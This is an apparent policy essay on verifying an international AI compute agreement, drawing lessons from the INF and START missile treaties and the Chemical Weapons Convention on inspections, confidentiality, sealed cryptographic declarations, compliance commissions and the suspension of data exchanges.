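Inspections can go wrong when sites also hold secrets unrelated to banned weapons, as happened in Iraq in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at offices of the Special Security Office. That organization had hidden the weapons programs, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

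The INF negotiations went better because both sides found the risks smaller than they had feared. American officials devised a factory sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals' objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting military strength.

Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests asking what other secrets an inspector would find near the chips. At Site A, a commercial building in Norway, there should be few military ones. Similarly, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of military bases. Intelligence agencies' data centers are a harder case. The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at such sites, though Scher and colleagues admit that other members might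 find this unfair. Under the draft, states are also asked to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. This is meant to make checks on use easier, but it would also expose fewer unrelated secrets to inspectors.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies and finds a "dead zone" where arms-control agreements almost never emerge. Technologies in this zone look the same in military and civilian use, so checking them takes intrusive inspections. They also have so many uses that inspections would reveal much unrelated information. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in this zone. They suggest limiting how states behave instead of what they possess, even though a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

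The risk of exposing secrets is a serious obstacle to any rule that requires inspectors to look inside AI systems, such as a check on how chips are used. It is a much smaller obstacle to declaring hardware, because an inspector can count the chips in a server without learning what they compute.

### What the missile treaties kept from the public

The two governments published the INF data in full, including coordinates and photographs, but did not release later notifications. START I was more cautious. Its coordinates and site diagrams went into a separate classified agreement, and an annex, the US Department of State's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002), set rules for 153 types of message:

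| Rule | Types of message | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Never public | 24 | Identifiers of mobile missiles; accidental losses; requests to display missiles in the open |
| May become public three months after the activity ends | 100 | Six-monthly data; completed journeys of spare missiles; plans to inspect |
| The same, unless the sender objects | 29 | Mobile missiles leaving for exercises; transfers to other countries |

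Washington and Moscow had to keep the coordinates, personal names and passport numbers in every type of message secret from the public and from other countries. They still sent each other all of this information, because neither could check a missile base without knowing where it was.

Similar rules would suit data centers. China could receive Site A's exact entry, while competitors, criminals and journalists saw only Norway's national total. These rules would not help a government that mainly feared a Chinese attack.

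### What inspectors could open, see and carry

The treaties let inspectors open only containers large enough to hold a treaty-limited item, so they could not open a filing cabinet at an SS-20 base. The same rule would protect nothing at a data center, because a small bag could hold enough chips to exceed the MIRI draft's threshold. Inspectors could instead be limited to rooms that meet the 12-kilowatt test, and would need a specific reason to enter an office.

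Warheads needed more protection, because the shape and arrangement of reentry vehicles can reveal a weapon's design. The host could cover the reentry vehicles before inspectors counted them, as long as the covers did not hamper the count. In 2005 the United States complained that some Russian covers did hamper it. New START required a separate cover for each reentry vehicle, which made the vehicles easier to count while still hiding their details.

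A similar cover could protect a server. When a technician opened the server at Site A, a plate with four windows could hide everything on the circuit boards except the markings on the four chips. The two sides would have to agree on a plate for each server model in advance, because otherwise an operator could use the plate to hide extra chips.

The treaties also restricted the equipment inspectors could use. American INF teams collected their permitted tools at an office in Frankfurt before flying to Moscow, according to Harahan, and the hosts could examine the tools on arrival. Under New START, if the host said that an object on a missile was not a warhead, inspectors could test it with a neutron detector. The detector could show whether the object was nuclear but revealed little about its design. At Site A, inspectors might likewise use a reader that the host and the technical body had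 approved, and leave their phones at the gate.

Time limits also helped protect secrets. Vaynman and Volpe point out that INF inspections ended after 13 years, partly so that neither side could study the other's bases indefinitely. A compute agreement could hardly set such a limit, because the chips would still be there after inspections ended.

### Soviet inspectors at American companies

INF inspections also affected private companies. Coe and Vaynman report that before the treaty, even some experts who usually supported arms control worried about "Soviets crawling around our most sensitive production facilities".

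The arrangement at Magna, Utah, avoided most of this. The plant belonged to a private company, Hercules, which still made motors for other missiles. The Soviet inspectors at its gates had no right to tour the workshops. In San Diego, a Soviet team did go inside Air Force Plant 19, a government-owned factory run by General Dynamics.

The American government helped the companies protect their secrets. Harahan notes that the head of the FBI chose the new inspection agency's deputy director for counterintelligence. In 1990 the Pentagon also started a program to help contractors prepare for inspections, for example by working out what to cover or move. No serious leak from either plant seems to have become public, although a successful spy would have kept it secret.

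Both companies were defense contractors, used to guards, security clearances and government orders. Site A's Norwegian landlord and Indian tenant have no such relationship with the American government, or perhaps with any government. Inspections would also burden competing companies, and a company that had to open its servers more often than its rivals would have reason to complain.

### How the chemical industry keeps its secrets

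The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent, because most of the plants it covers are ordinary businesses. A country may have to declare a factory that made more than 200 metric tons of common organic chemicals in the previous year. According to the OPCW (2026), which runs the declaration system, 66 countries had declared relevant activities for 2025 by the March 31, 2026 deadline, and another six had reported that they had none.

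Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection. The OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic, and 200 in both 2024 and 2025. At 200 a year, inspectors would visit an average site about once in 25 years, though they visit plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals much more often. Diplomat Magazine reported some years ago that the inspectors had passed 3,000 such visits, and the total is now well above that.

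Companies report to their own government, which passes the data on. In Britain, about 350 organizations a year supply information, and the law requires them to admit OPCW inspectors, as the UK National Authority's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains. Several rules protect what they disclose:

- For many chemicals, companies give their production as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 metric tons, instead of an exact figure.
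- Governments can mark information with one of three levels of secrecy, and OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that continue after they leave.
- During a challenge inspection, the host can cover equipment, log off computers and remove sensitive papers, provided it finds another way to answer the inspectors' concerns.
- A standing commission handles disputes between members and the OPCW over leaks.

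American law adds that the public cannot use freedom-of-information requests to obtain a company's confidential data from these declarations.

Declaring ranges instead of exact figures would be easy to copy but would hide too much from inspectors. If Norway declared that Site A had between 200,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents, the operator could add 59,000 chips without changing the entry. A range would suit a public summary, while the exact figure would go only to the treaty's technical body.

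Under the MIRI draft, that body would be less discreet than the OPCW. It would have to protect commercial secrets, but it would also have to give the United States and China everything it received or produced, unfiltered. Site A's serial numbers, network layout and inspection results would all go to both governments. Scher and colleagues propose this because neither government is likely to rely on somebody else's conclusions.

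Coe and Vaynman see the same difficulty with any neutral inspectorate. It could learn everything and report only whether a state had complied, but both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that the other side's spies had not penetrated it. The CIA reportedly penetrated the UN inspectorate in Iraq. A compromise might be to let American and Chinese officials examine the most sensitive evidence at the technical body's offices without taking copies.

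### What AI companies would want to hide

Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, gives a useful test in her foreword to Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*. Whatever the United States demands of Russian facilities, its own must also endure. For AI, this means that American companies would have to accept from Chinese inspectors whatever Washington wanted to see in China. They would probably object to revealing five things in particular:

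| Secret | How it might leak | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The entry's list of owners and users | Give each tenant a code; Norway keeps the names and reveals one only for a specific inquiry |
| Model designs | Checks on use; data on screens and drives | Leave programs out of the hardware declaration; switch servers off before opening them |
| Chip mix | Chip types, quantities and serial numbers | Publish only a range; seal the exact figures until an inspection |
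| Expansion plans | Notices of deliveries and new computer halls | Send them only to the technical body; delay any publication, as START I did |
| Security layout | Site diagrams showing guards, cameras and cable routes | Show only computer rooms, power and cooling; inspectors read the diagram on site and leave it there |

Customers' names are easy to protect because inspectors do not need them to count chips. Expansion plans are harder to keep secret, since satellite images can reveal a new data center more than a year before it opens. Chemical companies already disclose some of their plans. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025) covers declarations of what plants handling certain chemicals expect to do in the coming year.

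Model designs are the hardest to protect. A stolen copy of a trained model could be worth more than the building that houses it, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that poorly restrained verification could compromise sensitive information. A company might therefore readily accept a declaration of its chips but resist later steps to check how they are used.

### Sealing a list before opening it

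A state can also commit itself to a complete list without showing it to anyone. Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed a method for this, with North Korea in mind, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites, but North Korea did not want to hand over a list that could still be used for targeting if the talks collapsed.

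The method depends on a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single digit of the text changes the fingerprint completely. With a good function, nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the text or find two texts with the same fingerprint. Suppose that Norway has four large data centers, A to D, and wants to commit itself to a list that China can check later:

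1. Norway writes an entry for each site. It adds a long secret random number to each one, and a random number that China has just supplied, which proves that the entry is not an old one.
2. It calculates the fingerprint of each entry.
3. It joins the fingerprints of A and B and calculates the fingerprint of the pair, then does the same for C and D. Finally, it joins the two results and calculates one last fingerprint, called the root.
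4. Norway gives China only the root, which is 256 bits long, or 64 characters in the usual notation.
5. Months later, China chooses Site A for inspection. Norway hands over A's entry with its random numbers, the fingerprint of B, and the joint fingerprint of C and D.
6. China repeats the calculation. If it arrives at the same root, this is the entry that Norway sealed. China has learned nothing about the other three sites.

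The secret random number matters because an entry's other contents are easy to guess. Without it, if China knew everything in Site A's entry except a chip count below one million, it could use an ordinary computer to try every count within seconds and see which one matched.

An entry can also have layers. The outer layer of Site A's entry might contain the site's location and the fingerprint of an inner layer, which lists the number and type of chips there. Norway could reveal the outer layer when China chose the site and the inner layer when the inspectors arrived.

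The seal prevents Norway from changing an entry after it learns where the inspectors are going. If a country with 50 sites has falsified five entries and inspectors choose ten sites at random, they have a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five. Without a seal, the country could correct any false entries among the ten before the visits, and the inspectors would find nothing wrong. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using public random number generators to choose sites, so that neither side can accuse the other of rigging the selection.

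### Testing a sealed list for missing sites

Philippe and colleagues also found a way to check whether a suspicious site is on the list. They lay a grid over the map, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude, and give each point its own sealed entry. For North Korea this makes 151,200 points, nearly all of them sealed as empty. A grid over mainland Norway, from 57° to 72° north and 4° to 32° east, would have:

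(15 × 60) × (28 × 60) = 1,512,000 points

If Chinese analysts suspected a hidden data center, they would give Norway the coordinates, and Norway would reveal only the entry for that location. If the site was on the list, China could wait for a later inspection. If no site was listed there, inspectors would have to visit to confirm that nothing prohibited was there. A state that left out a site would risk exposure every time its rival asked about a location.

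China could obtain the whole map by asking about all 1,512,000 points, so an agreement would need a yearly limit on questions. Norway would also learn from each question where Chinese intelligence is looking. With an open list, analysts could compare every satellite photograph with the declaration in private, and they would lose much of that advantage with a sealed list.

### The limits of sealing

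Only inspectors can discover whether a sealed entry is false. If Norway sealed a false count for Site A, the calculation would still produce the right root.

Entries also go out of date. At 14 replacements a day, a sealed file of Site A's serial numbers would be wrong by evening. Norway would have to seal a new version with each register, or monthly if it reported replacements in batches. Philippe and colleagues suggest including the fingerprint of the previous version in each new one, so that nobody can change earlier versions undetected. The original text and random numbers must be preserved exactly, because a single lost digit would make an honest entry impossible to open.

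Brute force cannot realistically break a good seal. Finding two texts with the same 256-bit fingerprint would take about 2^128 attempts. Even at one attempt per operation, Site A, with 2.5 × 10^20 operations per second, would need about 43 billion years. A flaw in the hash function is a more plausible threat. Researchers have produced two different documents with the same fingerprint under an older function, SHA-1. Philippe and colleagues propose combining hash functions chosen by each side, so that the seal stays secure if at least one of the functions does.

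A simple seal also cannot show that the hidden entries add up to a declared total. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) addresses this problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. In a compute declaration, a country could prove that its sealed entries added up to two million H100-equivalents without showing how many were at each site. Inspectors would still have to check that the entries described real chips.

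Sealing the locations of the largest data centers is probably not worthwhile, since satellites can find them anyway. Sealing would be more useful for those centers' chip mix and network layout, and for the locations of smaller military clusters that a government would otherwise refuse to declare.

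## Settling discrepancies and keeping the exchange alive

No matter how much of a list stays sealed, inspectors will sometimes open an entry and find it wrong, usually because somebody has made a mistake or changed a building. The missile treaties left such cases to standing commissions of diplomats and technical experts. They corrected routine errors well, but they could not settle the disputes that ended the INF Treaty and New START's data exchange.

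### Three commissions without a judge

The INF Treaty had a Special Verification Commission, START I a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START a Bilateral Consultative Commission. The parties' own delegations made up each commission and met in private. The commissions had no neutral chairman to rule on disputes and could not bind an unwilling government by vote.

New START's commission had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, the US government had to brief the Senate before and after each meeting. Senators could therefore follow disputes that the public did not know about.

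START I's commission was more complicated because the breakup of the Soviet Union left the treaty with five parties. The US State Department's *JCIC Agreements* contains the rules the parties adopted in October 1992. A session had to open within 30 days of the date a party proposed. The United States could call a special session about an urgent concern with any of the four former Soviet states. Any of those states could call one about the United States, but not about each other. An agreement needed the signatures of the United States and at least one other party. The other parties then had 30 days to accept or object, and silence normally counted as consent.

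On the same day, the five countries corrected the declared data. They raised the Soviet Union's count of spare missiles for mobile launchers from 60 to 66, with a footnote explaining that the six extra SS-24s were the silo version. They lowered the American count of training launchers from 11 to 10, because Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been listed with one and should have been listed with none. START I took effect two years later. A compute agreement could likewise set up its commission early, so governments could correct their first lists before anyone had a legal reason to complain about them.

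### Redrawing the boundary at Teykovo

Teykovo, northeast of Moscow, was a base for truck-mounted long-range missiles. Russia had provided a site diagram dated March 20, 1995, and later wanted to leave parts of the base outside the inspection boundary, which required the other parties' agreement. The US State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements (“S” Series)* (2002) shows how the parties made the change:

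1. They agreed on a new diagram of the base's maintenance facility, which they kept classified.
2. On May 8, 1996, representatives of all five countries initialed a short statement that adopted the new boundary.
3. Inspectors lost access to the excluded land, unless it lay within the boundary of another inspection site.
4. The change took effect on the latest of three dates: when the statement entered into force, when Russia sent its notification, or when the notification said the change would happen. Russia therefore could not backdate it.

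On June 17, 1997, the parties agreed to at least nine more boundary changes, using almost the same wording for each, including changes at the American missile bases of Malmstrom, Grand Forks and Ellsworth. At Pavlograd in Ukraine, buildings removed from one inspection site stayed open to inspectors as part of another. The new diagrams for the American bases dated from March 1996, so agreement may have taken about 15 months.

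This was slow but fairly harmless, because inspectors kept their access until the new boundary took effect. The same rule would suit Site A. If the operator emptied one of the two computer halls and Norway asked to exclude it, inspectors could keep visiting until they were satisfied that the chips had gone to another declared site. But inspection rights for a new hall should begin as soon as Norway reports it, whether or not a commission has met.

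### The 9M729 dispute

The right to carry out INF inspections ended in 2001, but the ban on missiles had no end date. After 2001, the parties still had satellites, the rule against interfering with them, the Special Verification Commission and the right to withdraw at six months' notice.

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) describes the dispute over a new Russian cruise missile. Press reports date the first American suspicions to 2008. The Obama administration began telling members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014. It did not call a meeting of the commission until October 2016. The delegations met that November and exchanged complaints but made no progress. By the end of the year, Russia had reportedly moved one unit with the missile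 from a test range to another base.

The United States had given Russia considerable detail, including the coordinates of tests, the companies involved and the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis. It published very little of this, and no official publicly named the missile, the 9M729, until November 2017. The Russian government had at first refused to acknowledge that the missile existed. It later said that the 9M729 existed but could not fly 500 kilometers, the shortest range the treaty banned.

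In January 2019 Russia showed a launcher and a launch canister to journalists and foreign military attachés, and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometers. American officials stayed away, arguing that displaying a missile could not prove its range. According to Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, Russia had tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-range tests of ship- and aircraft-launched missiles from fixed test launchers, so neither type of test alone would have looked like a clear violation.

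Inspections would probably not have settled this dispute even if they had continued. INF inspectors could visit only listed sites, and they could not have learned how far a missile had flown by measuring it. The commission could record an agreement but could not make Russia hand over its test data.

*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) puts much of the blame for the treaty's collapse on the failure to make full use of the commission. It advises governments to raise concerns early and confidentially, before public accusations harden positions. Co-author Nikolai Sokov helped negotiate the INF Treaty and START I for Moscow, so this advice deserves weight. Eight years from first suspicion to a commission meeting seems far too long. But Russia denied the accusation in private too, so meeting earlier might only have produced the same denial sooner.

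Some disputes about chips would be much easier to settle. If two governments disagreed about a chip's speed, their experts could time the same test program on it. An accusation that Site A had run a prohibited program last month would be more like the 9M729 case. The evidence might come from a spy or an intercepted message, which the accuser would not want to reveal, and counting the chips again would not resolve the accusation. Only records that the operator had begun keeping before the dispute, such as saved copies of the model, could help much.

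### How New START's data exchange stopped

New START's verification broke down in stages over three years:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | Both sides agreed to pause inspections because of COVID-19 |
| June 2022 | The United States was ready to receive Russian inspectors again |
| August 2022 | Russia refused an American inspection |
| November 2022 | Russia postponed a planned session of the commission |
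| February 21, 2023 | Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation |
| February 28, 2023 | Russia gave formal notice and stopped sending notifications |
| March 2023 | Russia rejected an emergency session, and neither side handed over its six-monthly data |
| June 1, 2023 | The United States stopped its notifications, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and withheld missile-test data |

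Russia's reasons for suspending New START had little to do with errors in either side's list. Putin announced the suspension in a speech to parliament (Bugos 2023, *Russia Suspends New START*). His conditions for resuming were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that France and Britain join arms control talks, according to Liang and Kimball. A commission set up to discuss warhead counts could not have met either condition. A separate US-Russian dialogue on nuclear stability had already ended in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service.

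The American government considered the suspension legally invalid. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes the US response as proportionate and reversible, which international law requires of such countermeasures. The United States continued its notifications for three months after Russia stopped. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*, the two governments held talks shortly before the United States ended its notifications, but Russia refused to change course.

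Both governments said they would still respect New START's numerical limits. The United States continued to give notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement and of major nuclear exercises under one from 1989, and Russia said it would keep sending launch notices. These notices came under separate agreements, so suspending New START did not end them. In May 2023 the United States also published its overall totals, a small part of the data it was withholding from Russia.

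The Quincy Institute's *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START* points out that deployed warheads became much harder to monitor than launchers and bombers. The United States no longer received counts of the warheads at each Russian base or on each missile at an inspected base, and Russia lost the same details about American forces.

Russia's last declared total, for September 2022, was 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, so even a small increase could have put Russia over. In its report on 2024, the US State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits. The department said that restoring the data and inspections would have reduced the remaining uncertainty but not removed it. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would respect the limits but declined to discuss the American concerns.

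### Who decides under the MIRI draft

The missile treaties left verification to the parties themselves. Scher and colleagues would add two permanent bodies. A technical body would receive the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to definitions. An Executive Council above it would set the budget, appoint the technical body's head for four years and handle disputes. The council would initially consist of only the United States and China, which could amend the whole agreement by consensus. A member such as Norway could recommend an amendment or complain about another member, but it would have no vote.

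Unlike New START's arrangements, a permanent technical body could keep working after a major member stopped reporting. The missile data exchange ended once two governments stopped sending data, because nobody else took part. If China stopped reporting under the MIRI draft, the technical body would still receive registers from Norway and the other members, and it could keep its inspectors and records ready for China's return.

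The Council's voting rule is a serious weakness. A challenge inspection needs consensus, so China could veto an inspection of a suspected data center on its territory, and the United States could do the same. A finding that either country had violated the agreement would also need that country's vote. The Council could act against a third country such as Norway, but it could not impose a decision in a dispute between its two members, just as the Special Verification Commission could not.

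The consequences could be worse, because one veto could block the peaceful way of checking a suspicion. A state with credible evidence of a dangerous project could then turn to the military action that the draft permits as a last resort. The Council would review such an action, but the state would not need its approval first.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. On a council of two, the simplest equivalent would be to deny the accused country a vote. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, which should prevent the worst abuse.

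For routine changes to definitions, START I's rule on silence would probably work better than a Council vote. When a company releases a new chip, the technical body could assign it a provisional value in H100-equivalents that day. The value would become final after 30 days unless a member objected. New chips would count from the day of release, and diplomats would have to meet only about disputed values.

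### How long a discrepancy can wait

START I allowed 30 days to convene a session, while the MIRI draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself. The right deadline depends on what someone could do with the missing chips in the meantime. At 40% of its maximum speed, each chip in Site A performs 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, so the time needed for a prohibited run is:

time in seconds = 10^24 ÷ (number of chips × 9.89 × 10^14)

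| Chips unaccounted for | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days |
| 390 | 30 days |
| 1,008 (1% of Site A) | 11.6 days |
| 2,340 | 5 days |
| 10,080 (10% of Site A) | 28 hours |

If the missing chips were working together in one secret cluster, START I's 30-day deadline would be short enough for up to about 390 chips, and the draft's five-day deadline for up to about 2,340. If more were missing, inspectors would need access within hours. For a few dozen chips, a month is a reasonable time to search the records, and a five-day deadline would mostly produce hasty answers.

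The size of an error alone is a poor guide to whether it was innocent. It is more useful to ask whether the state reported the mistake before anyone else found it, and whether it can show where the items are. The 1992 correction raised the Soviet figure for spare mobile missiles by 10%, but the footnote identified all six additional missiles, so nobody needed to suspect a hidden force.

The direction of a state's errors can also help show whether they are honest. If honest mistakes were equally likely to make a total too high or too low, the chance of ten in a row being too low would be (1/2)^10, or about one in 1,000. The real chance is higher, because a company is more likely to forget a server than to invent one, but a long run of low totals would still justify extra inspections. Other omissions arise because states read the text differently, as with the SS-23s, and a commission should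 settle those by changing the wording for everyone.

### Data that a rival already has

A government that suspends an exchange can withhold its next list but cannot take back the earlier ones. Russia and the United States presumably still have each other's data from September 2022. Chip counts go out of date quickly, but Site A's coordinates would still be correct even if the operator replaced every chip. An old list therefore remains useful for choosing targets long after it is too outdated for verification.

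Before the first exchange, the agreement should specify what happens to this information. Secrecy duties could continue after a state leaves, and the most sensitive entries could stay sealed until an inspection. The MIRI draft also needs an exception to its rule that the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives. Under the current wording, China could stop reporting its own chips and still receive Norway's registers.

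Suspension may be more likely than withdrawal. A state that withdrew from the MIRI agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, send all its covered clusters abroad or disable them. Few governments would agree to this if they were leaving to build more powerful AI. They would more likely stop reporting but remain members, as Russia did. The draft could prepare for this with graduated responses, such as withholding equivalent data first and restricting chip deliveries later.

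### Suspension when stocks grow quickly

A suspension might be more dangerous for chips than for missiles because chip stocks change much faster. The missile figures below are the totals the two governments published. The Huawei figures are running totals from the SemiAnalysis shipment estimates, and the last row uses the finding in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months.

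| | Start of year | End of year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deployed missiles and bombers, from September 2021 | 665 | 659 | −1% |
| Russian deployed missiles and bombers, from September 2021 | 527 | 540 | +2% |
| Russian deployed warheads, from September 2021 | 1,458 | 1,549 | +6% |
| Huawei AI chips shipped since the start of 2024, from December 2024 | 507,000 | 1,312,000 | +159% |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers, typical year | 1 | 2.5 | +150% |

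The Huawei row overstates growth somewhat because it leaves out chips shipped before 2024 and any that have since failed. The last row describes the largest systems, not a whole country's stock. Still, 2.5-fold growth a year is a plausible rough figure for a country building quickly. At that rate, the last declaration before a suspension would cover about 80% of the country's capacity after 90 days and 40% after a year. When New START expired, Russia's last list was about three years and five months old. A chip list that old would cover only 4% of capacity.

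However, the missile figures come from years when both sides observed limits. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both deployed arsenals could nearly double without those limits. The United States could load up to 800 nuclear weapons onto bombers, beginning within days or weeks. Adding 400 to 500 warheads to submarines would take many months, and refilling 50 empty silos would probably take several years. An AI agreement might also slow growth in computing, since the MIRI draft would ban research into more efficient chips.

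If a country suspended the exchange, its rival could still see new large data centers by satellite, but would have much more doubt about small clusters and about how full the large buildings were.

During a suspension, the most urgent danger would come from chips already on the list. Site A could complete a prohibited run within three hours of the inspectors' departure, without adding any chips. The closest equivalent in the missile treaties is bombers, which already exist and only need to be loaded, but loading them takes days. Fast growth in the number of chips makes a suspension worse, but the loss of checks on how chips are used would matter sooner.

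An agreement should therefore include some checks on use that do not depend on visits. New START's notifications continued for almost three years after inspections stopped. Sensors and network taps that report automatically might also keep working after inspections end, although a host could disconnect them. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for missile verification without inspectors, in which countries would cooperate to make their forces easier to monitor by satellite. That would work less well for chips, which satellites cannot see. The 1988 agreement on launch notices may be a better precedent. If the United States and China put automatic monitoring of their largest clusters in a separate agreement, a quarrel over the main treaty would be less likely to end the monitoring.
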